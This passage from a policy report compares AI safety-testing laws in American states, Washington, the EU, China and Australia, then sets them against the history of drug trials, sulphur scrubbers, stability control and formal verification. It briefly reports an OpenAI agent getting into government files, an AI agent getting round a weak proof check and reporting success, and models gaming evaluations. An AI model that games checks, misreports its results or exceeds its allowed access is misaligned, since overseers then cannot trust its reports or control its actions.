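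| China, generative AI rules | Public services that can influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and register | Internet regulator | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | August 2023 |
| Australia, proposed bill | Leading developers operating there | Allow independent evaluation | Not settled | Not settled | Not passed |

### The three state laws

SB 53 made California the first state with a law specifically about the safety of the most capable AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It applies to "frontier developers", which are those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

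Every frontier developer has to publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers below the revenue limit need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A start-up could therefore train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and comply without running any safety tests. A large developer must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision.

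A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. This indirectly requires testing, but the developer decides how much. A developer that promises expert red teaming in biology breaks the law if it skips the red teaming, while one that promises only a question set needs to run only that. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored before SB 53 took effect had a median score of 18%, so a company could keep promises like these without much testing.

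An official analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. There is a reasonable argument for starting this way. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own tests but makes them disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. But California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be, and a vague framework gives the attorney general little to enforce.

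New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments replaced the original definition of a large developer with California's revenue limit and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that spent $150 million training a model but earned only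 $50 million a year would have had the full duties under the original definition, but would now be exempt from most of them.

Illinois went further than California by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide for developers, calls it the first law to require such audits. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier AI models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

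The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements. This is closer to the compliance reviews described earlier than to new testing, because an auditor could confirm that a company had run every test it promised without running any itself. A thorough auditor might repeat a sample of the tests, as Brundage and colleagues would expect at their second level of assurance, but SB 315 doesn't clearly require it. Illinois also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries cover models the company has not released, which a report at release would miss.

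All three states have set fines that a leading developer could easily afford. In the earlier example, a week's delay to a new Anthropic model cost about $64 million, so the $3 million fine for a repeated violation equals about eight hours of delay. It is 0.006% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A flat fine affects small developers most, but most of the duties in the state laws apply only to large ones. Breaking a safety law also puts a company's reputation at risk, which may worry it more than the fine.

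### Voluntary tests in Washington

The federal government has no power to make a developer test a model before release. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that it authorises no compulsory licence or permit. It sets up a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

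An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At the same $64 million a week, waiting 90 days would cost a leading developer about $820 million, and waiting 30 days would cost about $270 million. These are upper limits, because the government can test while the developer is still finishing its own work.

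The order's threshold improves on those in the state laws by measuring what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it, so it could cover a small company's model that is unusually good at hacking. But developers can't see the threshold, and participation is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the standards.

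*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline. The White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies but had no plans to publish it, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could use them to train its model to pass, but keeping the procedure secret makes less sense because it prevents developers that weren't at the meeting from adopting it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

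Voluntary tests can still affect releases, as when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre also signed agreements that allow it to evaluate models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the centre, now called CAISSI, is a weak substitute for a regulator. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

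On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord that they described as "morally binding". The companies agreed to internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards, according to the Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), but a company that breaks the accord faces no fine. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the companies keep their promise, their testing will become more thorough before the Illinois audits begin. The accord won't make testing more common among developers, because the signatories already tested more than most.

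### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would replace the voluntary system, but none had become law by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Disputes over states' powers stalled the draft in the House, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a data training company.

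Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with members of both parties. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said the bill focused on only "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models. It could therefore make audits routine for those companies nationwide while changing little for other developers.

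Senate negotiators considered a much stronger rule. Under their draft, developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. In October, leading Democrats put forward separate plans, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

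The Senate draft would also override state laws, so a federal law could reduce what developers have to do. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other groups asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. If a federal law leaves state law in place, SB 315 provides some protection against weaker federal rules. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own audit requirement only if those rules also require independent audits.

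### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to test for dangerous abilities. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

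The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories normally send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it.

The code also expects independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code suggests searching through a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This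 second exception is sensible while few evaluators exist, but it means that some models may be tested only by their own developers.

The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the original signatories. But in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Meta had published far more about its tests than Mistral, so whether a company signed is a poor guide to how much it tells the public about its testing.

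One reason is that the EU's rules are in a sense the reverse of California's. A developer must test, but it reports mainly to the AI Office. Under the code, it has to publish only a summary, and only where this would help others assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office can tell whether Mistral ran every required test on Large 3 or very few, but outsiders can't, because the model could appear as "Not mentioned" in the institute's table either way.

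The Commission can demand source code and model weights, appoint experts and evaluate a model itself (Mills, 2026, *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the highest fine in Illinois and more than the earlier estimate for a 90-day delay. A large developer that expected the Commission to catch it would therefore lose money by skipping the tests.

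It is less clear whether developers expect this. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before then into compliance. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge how strict the AI Office will be, and Mills notes that there are still no settled standards for the evaluations. A developer could argue that a cheap question set reflects the state of the art in some field, and the AI Office would have to show that it does not.

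The Act has no revenue limit, so a start-up that trains a model above 10²⁵ operations has the same basic duties as Google. The code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways and offers them help from the AI Office, for example in finding outside evaluators. But they still have to test their models, whereas in the American states a company with little revenue only has to publish some basic facts.

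### China

China comes closest to making testing universal. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no threshold for computation or revenue. Any company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this covers almost every general-purpose chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025 and has registered hundreds more since.

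China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets the requirements an AI service has to meet. The standard is officially only recommended, but companies follow it because regulators use it when deciding whether to register a service. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

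To test for these, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs a set of questions the model should refuse and a set it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. There are separate checks on the training data.

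A start-up can afford these tests. At the price per answer in the Nigerian fraud study, a thousand short answers would cost less than 50 cents, although people have to write the questions and review many of the answers. A company that fails can't legally offer its service, which is a much stronger incentive than a $1 million fine.

But the tests are poorly suited to finding dangerous abilities. A model could pass with bad answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, which may be tolerable for biased remarks but not for instructions on making a virus. The questions also check only single answers, not whether the model could break into a network over several hours or help a novice through weeks of laboratory work. In the terms used earlier, China's requirements have high breadth and coverage but little depth, which fits Alibaba's and Z.ai's uneven results on the refusal benchmarks.

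The rules also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. A developer that releases an open-weight model for download abroad may not be providing a service under the rules. China's assessment therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone tested the version people in other countries are running.

China has begun to pay more attention to severe risks. The standard is based on a technical document from February 2024 that called for companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but included no tests for these risks. Version 2.0 of the country's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in more detail. If regulators added a few hundred questions on these subjects to the existing assessment,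 nearly every Chinese chatbot would soon have to pass them, since the system for checking already exists. Agent tests and uplift trials would be much harder to add, because start-ups can't run them quickly and local officials can't easily check the results.

### Australia's proposal

Australia's bill would require leading developers operating there to let independent evaluators test their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. Mills reports that Parliament had not passed it by 11 November 2026. Australian officials argue that voluntary rules are not enough, citing an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an old Medicare data portal. The bill could improve external testing of models that developers already sell in Australia, but the country's small market gives it limited power over developers elsewhere, who could delay releasing a model there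 or not release it there at all.

### How a threshold limits the duty to large firms

Training operations are easy to estimate before anyone has tested a model. A common rule is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of data:

**training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A threshold based on computation can therefore miss a model that is nearly as capable as the leading ones, especially if its developer has good algorithms or trains it on a stronger model's outputs.

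Small companies fall below the threshold because that much computing is expensive. An H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, assuming it runs at 40% of its peak speed. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $170 million at the earlier rental price of $2.50 an hour. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cost about $17 million. These rough figures cover the computing for a single successful run, but not staff, data or failed experiments.

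A fixed threshold becomes less exclusive over time. If a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cost of reaching 10²⁶ operations halves about every 21 months and falls to $17 million in just under six years. Companies are also spending more, and Epoch AI's figures for spending and chip performance together imply that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A developer that uses a tenth as much computation as the leader, and grows equally fast, therefore crosses any fixed threshold about 17 months after the leader does.

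Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models this would cover by projecting growth in the computation for AI training and how developers would divide it between large and small models. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶, with 90% confidence in each range. They also expected the number of new models above the threshold to rise every year. Since one company may train ten of these models, the number of developers with a duty to test will be much smaller than the number of models.

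Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest model so far. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, it would apply to only about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would save regulators work and spare companies that are no longer near the frontier, but it could also exempt dangerous models just because larger ones exist. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to produce a model that can help make a weapon, they will still be enough in 2028, when many more companies can afford them.

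The European Commission can change its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. The American states' heavier duties apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue limit, so they won't spread automatically as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10²⁶ therefore greatly overstates how many developers will have to publish risk assessments in California, but it is a better guide to how many models will need the short report.

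### Should small firms be exempt?

The usual argument for exempting small companies is that the fixed costs of testing take a much larger share of their revenue. A rule that only large companies can afford to follow would also protect them from competition, and might discourage start-ups that would have built safer products. Most small developers have weak models, so without an exemption the government would spend much of its time reading reports about models that pose no danger.

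This argument is convincing for the thousands of companies that train small models, but they are already far below the computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The revenue limit matters only for a company that has crossed that threshold, which has spent around $170 million on a single training run. A $1 million testing programme would add about 0.6% to the cost of its model, however little revenue it has. The limit therefore mostly helps well-funded companies that have not started to earn much, and these may be releasing their first very capable model when their safety staff have the least experience.

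The exemption will be easier to defend as computing gets cheaper. Once 10²⁶ operations cost $17 million, some companies using that much computing will be small, and the same programme would add about 6% to that cost, as it already would at the EU's threshold.

The harm a dangerous model can do doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, though, so a complete exemption leaves a gap that grows as more companies cross the threshold. A law could narrow that gap by making the Frontier Model Forum's sequence of tests compulsory for any developer above a low computation threshold. A start-up could then stop after the automated benchmarks if its model was weak, but would have to run the expensive tests if the model was dangerous.

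None of the regimes in the table works quite like this. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its abilities or number of users justify it. But the Commission first has to find out what the model can do, and a developer below the threshold doesn't have to run the tests needed to establish that.

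## How other costly safety practices became routine or stayed rare

Other industries have had costly safety practices that often protected people other than the company paying for them. Every new drug in the United States goes through clinical trials because a company can't sell it otherwise. Power companies installed sulphur scrubbers where governments pushed them to, and the scrubbers got cheaper as more were built. Carmakers were already adding electronic stability control to many cars when the American government required it on all of them. Software developers rarely proved their programs correct because the proofs took experts years, though AI made such proofs much cheaper in 2026.

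### Drug trials

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new drug without showing the government that it was safe. The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to 180 days to block a new drug if the company had not adequately shown its safety. The Act did not require the company to show that the drug worked.

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry. Critics complained that companies made small changes to existing drugs, patented the results and promoted them to doctors with exaggerated claims. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that the hearings would have led to a new law if not for thalidomide, a drug linked to severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, but some doctors had received it for experiments with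 little supervision.

The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Companies also had to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA, which could change or stop the trials. The amendments also removed the 180-day limit, so the FDA could take as long as it needed.

Testing then became much more expensive. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Consumer prices only about doubled over the same period, so inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase. Development time grew from a couple of years to most of a decade.

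Companies could not avoid these costs by skipping the trials, but they could introduce fewer drugs. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs with a chemical formula nobody had sold before fell from an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 to 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The law may not have caused all of this, since the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, based on earlier prescription sales and spending on doctors. The model explained 80% of the variation from 1948 to 1962, including most of the drop after 1959, and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than the actual number. The United States also introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

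Peltzman then compared what patients lost by going without effective drugs with what they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He estimated a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. This figure is less certain than the fall in the number of new drugs. The model relied on only 15 years of data, and the calculation left out effects on drug safety, which might be the law's largest benefit.

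Policymakers were unreceptive to such calculations, according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, but economists still argue about how strict the FDA should be. *Peltzman Revisited*, for example, found that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. That supports Peltzman's point that delay can do great harm, although an approval in a pandemic is far from typical.

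The rules also helped large companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major reason drug development had become costlier and riskier, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. A company with many products is more likely to survive an expensive failed trial than a company with only one.

Every new drug sold has therefore been tested, but this is partly because companies that can't pay for trials don't sell new drugs. If governments made an uplift trial a condition of releasing any AI model, every new model would have one, but there would probably be fewer developers.

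### Sulphur scrubbers

A scrubber treats a power station's exhaust gas with limestone and water, which turn most of the sulphur dioxide into gypsum. This reduces acid rain and protects people's health, but it earns the power company almost nothing. *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004) concludes that there is no significant demand for such equipment unless governments act.

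The first American limit on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired plants, set in 1971, allowed companies to burn low-sulphur coal instead of installing scrubbers. In 1979 a stricter rule effectively required a scrubber on every new plant. Germany required scrubbers on all its large existing coal plants from 1984. A 1990 American law capped total emissions and let companies choose between scrubbers, cleaner coal and buying permits from one another. By 2004 about 30% of American coal-fired capacity had scrubbers. Scrubbers had become standard on new plants, but the owners of many older plants had cheaper ways to comply.

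The history of another pollution control suggests that the laws caused this spread. Selective catalytic reduction removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust gas. Japan's power companies began using it in the 1970s and Germany's in the mid-1980s, after their governments set strict limits. American coal plants faced weaker limits and did not install their first units until 1993. Once the limits tightened, Rubin and colleagues expected American capacity to reach at least 100 gigawatts by 2004. The weaker limits were probably not the only reason for the delay, because engineers also worried that the equipment would not work well with America's high-sulphur coal.

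As companies built more scrubbers, the cost of each new one fell. Economists describe this with an experience curve:

**cost of a new unit = a × x⁻ᵇ**

Here x is the total capacity built so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. The learning rate, 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, is the share by which the cost falls each time total capacity doubles. Rubin and colleagues found a learning rate of 11% for the cost of building a scrubber. At that rate, growth in total capacity from 1 to 100 gigawatts, about 6.6 doublings, cuts the cost by 54%. Their learning rate for running costs was roughly 22%, but they based it on engineers' projections rather than actual spending.

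The curve leaves out the first few years, when costs rose. IEA GHG's *Estimating the Future Trends in the Cost of CO2 Capture Technologies* (2006), which Rubin also led, explains that the estimates from the late 1960s were too optimistic. Engineers had little data on corrosion and assumed they could use cheap materials. They also underestimated problems such as mineral deposits and waste disposal. Power companies then had to build many first-generation scrubbers quickly to meet the new rules, which left little time to learn from mistakes.

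It seems to be common for a new technology's costs to rise before they fall. *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2007) examined seven technologies, including scrubbers, with learning rates of 5% to 27% for construction costs. Data from the earliest years were available for four of them, and costs rose at first in all four, mainly because the early designs performed poorly or broke down. A government that requires a new kind of AI test should therefore expect the first few rounds to cost more than the test's developers predict.

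Costs can also rise again. Power Magazine's *What's That Scrubber Going to Cost?* reports that the average scrubber price in its 2007 survey was $319 per kilowatt, 21% higher than in the 2005 survey. At that price, a scrubber for a 500-megawatt plant would cost about $160 million. The article attributes cost overruns to rising commodity prices.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) automatically brakes individual wheels to help a driver whose car starts to skid. Carmakers introduced it on expensive models in the mid-1990s. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the final rule from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that about 29% of new light vehicles had ESC in the 2006 model year. Carmakers planned to raise this to 71% by 2011. The rule instead required them to put it on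 55% of their vehicles in the year from September 2008 and on all of them from September 2011.

Adding ESC cost about $111 for a vehicle that already had antilock brakes and $479 for one that needed both. Most vehicles would have had both by 2011 anyway, so the rule added an average of $58 per vehicle, or about $985 million a year. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that NHTSA put the benefits as high as $11.4 billion.

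Crash data had given buyers and carmakers good reason to want ESC. NHTSA estimated that it reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for SUVs. The agency also estimated that ESC would prevent 5,300 to 9,600 deaths a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. The rule accounted for 1,547 to 2,534 of the prevented deaths, so more than 70% of the benefit would have come from ESC that carmakers already planned to install.

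That share probably overstates what the market would have achieved by itself. In 2005 Congress had told NHTSA to write a rule on rollovers by 2009, so carmakers may have been planning for a future requirement. Voluntary adoption was also much slower for some heavy vehicles. The Department of Transportation (2015) expected that without a rule, 80% of the new large buses it wanted to cover would have ESC in 2018, but only 34% of new truck tractors would.

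NHTSA wrote the rule for light vehicles before it had a complete test. It could test whether a car would spin out by having a machine steer sharply at 50 miles per hour and measuring how quickly the car stopped rotating. A car that hardly responded to the steering wheel could pass this test, so NHTSA also required a minimum response to steering. China's limit on how often a chatbot may refuse acceptable questions serves the same purpose. But NHTSA had no reliable test for understeer, in which a car keeps going straight instead of turning, and expected to need several years to develop one. Rather than wait, it specified the equipment a car must have and required carmakers to provide technical documents on request.

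Manufacturers that made fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year for the American market were exempt from the gradual schedule, but they still had to put ESC on all their vehicles from September 2011. This gave them more time without leaving their customers permanently unprotected. The revenue limit in California's AI law, by contrast, has no end date.

### Formal verification of software

Formal verification means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, an exact description of what it should do. Testing can cover only some of the situations a program might face, while a proof covers every situation the specification describes.

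The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that seL4 took 2.2 person-years to develop and another 20.5 to prove correct. The total cost was about $3 million for roughly 8,700 lines of code, or $362 per line.

About nine of those 20.5 person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected writing and proving another kernel like seL4 to take 8 person-years, about twice their estimate for developing one without a proof. But developers would also have to update the proof whenever they changed the program. Small improvements to seL4 that took about a day to write took another two or three days to verify, and a larger one took five person-months.

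Such delays are hard to accept for a company that updates its software every week, and no general law requires proofs. Formal verification therefore stayed limited to a few critical systems, such as some used in defence. Hickey (2026) writes in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* that for sixty years it was affordable only for exceptional products.

AI has quickly changed the cost of formal verification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel for teaching, in 102 days. Even if both worked on it full time, that is less than 0.6 person-years. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also rented several computers.

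The subscriptions make the project look cheaper than it was. The agents processed 174.3 billion input tokens, nearly all of them stored from earlier steps, and wrote 235.3 million. At assumed retail prices of $0.50 per million stored tokens, $5 per million for other input and $25 per million for output, this would have cost about $104,000. That is still about a thirtieth of what seL4 cost, but the two kernels and their proofs differ, and the figure excludes the researchers' time.

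Another estimate suggests a much smaller saving. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates model fees of $0.9 million to $1.8 million by multiplying the 70,000 to 140,000 separate statements in seL4's proof by $12.60, an existing AI system's average cost per problem. But the $12.60 comes from benchmark problems, and a real project's cost depends on the model and how much text the agent can reuse.

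Other projects were faster still. According to *SafeJIT* (2026), AI agents directed by one researcher took about ten working days to write and verify the first version of SafeJIT, a program that runs the web language JavaScript. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes using AI agents to write and verify security software, estimated that the cost of this level of assurance had fallen by a factor of 20 to 40.

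Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the size of the work in its title, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts it at a billion lines. People could not have written even the smaller amount by hand.

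Keles's conclusion that AI has made formal verification mainstream is true of interest in the subject, but there is still little evidence of how many companies routinely verify their products. In Anthropic's project, two companies verified 123 libraries, which doesn't mean that 123 teams adopted the practice. Someone will also have to update the proofs as the libraries change.

A proof can also give false confidence if the specification is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes defects that survived verification, including an encryption component that worked correctly with only one set of parameters. In another case, an AI agent got round a weak check and reported success. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, deciding what to prove becomes the hardest part. They work for a company that sells verification services, but these defects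 support their argument.

### Comparing the four cases

| Practice | Who benefits most | What happened to the cost | When the law came | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Patients | Rose 10- to 20-fold by 1976, before inflation | Safety in 1938, effectiveness in 1962 | All new drugs |
| Scrubbers | The public | Rose at first, then fell 11% per doubling of capacity | Before widespread use | About 30% of American coal capacity by 2004 |
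| Stability control | Drivers and passengers | $111 to $479 per vehicle in 2005 prices | After 29% of new vehicles had it | All new light vehicles, with few exceptions |
| Formal verification | Software users and people who depend on them | High for decades, then fell sharply by 2026 | No general requirement | A few critical systems, now growing |

Whether these practices spread depended on law and buyer demand as well as cost. Drug trials became universal even as they got more expensive, because the law required them. Scrubbers got cheaper mainly after laws created a market for them, so waiting for the price to fall first might have meant waiting indefinitely. Cost mattered most for formal verification, which no law required and few buyers demanded.

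Adoption also depends on whether the buyer benefits. A driver who pays $479 for stability control is less likely to die in a crash, so carmakers can charge for it. A power company's customers get the same electricity with or without a scrubber. In the earlier formula, the private benefit b was high for stability control and close to zero for scrubbers.

Checking a coding agent for false claims is more like stability control in cars, while a biology test is more like a power-plant scrubber. If biology tests follow the same path as scrubbers, the leading developers' example won't be enough to make them standard. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began testing for dangerous abilities before any law clearly required it, while power companies had little reason to install scrubbers voluntarily.

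These four cases can't show how likely a costly safety practice is to spread, because people keep long records of practices that succeeded, while one that a few companies tried and dropped may leave no cost figures. Three of the four became routine on at least some new products, but that doesn't mean AI testing has a 75% chance of becoming routine. Adding web encryption or surgical checklists would not remove this bias.

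The learning rates have the same problem, because researchers can measure them only for equipment that companies kept building. Even for that equipment, costs sometimes rise, which gives a negative learning rate. Rubin and colleagues (2004) cite reviews of energy technologies with learning rates from −14% to 34% and a median of 16%.

### Where AI testing differs

AI models change much faster than the products in these cases. A company that spends $24 million developing a drug and sells it for 15 years spends $1.6 million per year of sales. If it had to replace the drug every six months at the same cost, it would spend $48 million a year. An AI developer can avoid some of this repeated spending only if test results from one model hold for similar ones. A 180-day approval process, the longest the FDA could take before 1962, might also end after the developer has a newer model ready.

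Learning rates are also harder to apply to AI testing, because the job changes with each generation of models. Rubin and colleagues could hold the job constant. They compared the cost, at different times, of removing 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant that burned high-sulphur coal.

Regulators also have no agreed test to require. An instrument can measure how much sulphur dioxide leaves a chimney, and a drug trial can check whether patients recover. Experts' ratings of how much a model helps with a weapon are much less clear-cut.

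The stability control rule shows that a government doesn't always have to wait for a complete test before acting. Regulators could require AI developers to run the best tests available, keep records and explain their decisions, much as the EU now does. But NHTSA had crash data showing that stability control saved lives. Regulators have no comparable evidence that AI models that pass a particular safety test cause fewer disasters.

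## Demand from buyers, insurers and courts

A company may pay for safety tests even where no law requires them. A large customer can refuse to buy an untested product, an insurer can charge more to cover it or refuse to cover it, and a court can order compensation for harm that a test would have prevented. Each of these raises b, the private benefit of testing in the earlier adoption formula. Electrical goods and cars show how much such pressure can achieve.

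### How fire insurers backed a testing laboratory

The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago had miles of new electrical wiring close to cheap, flammable building materials. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, says that fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. They sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring, and agreed to insure the fair at least partly because of his inspections.

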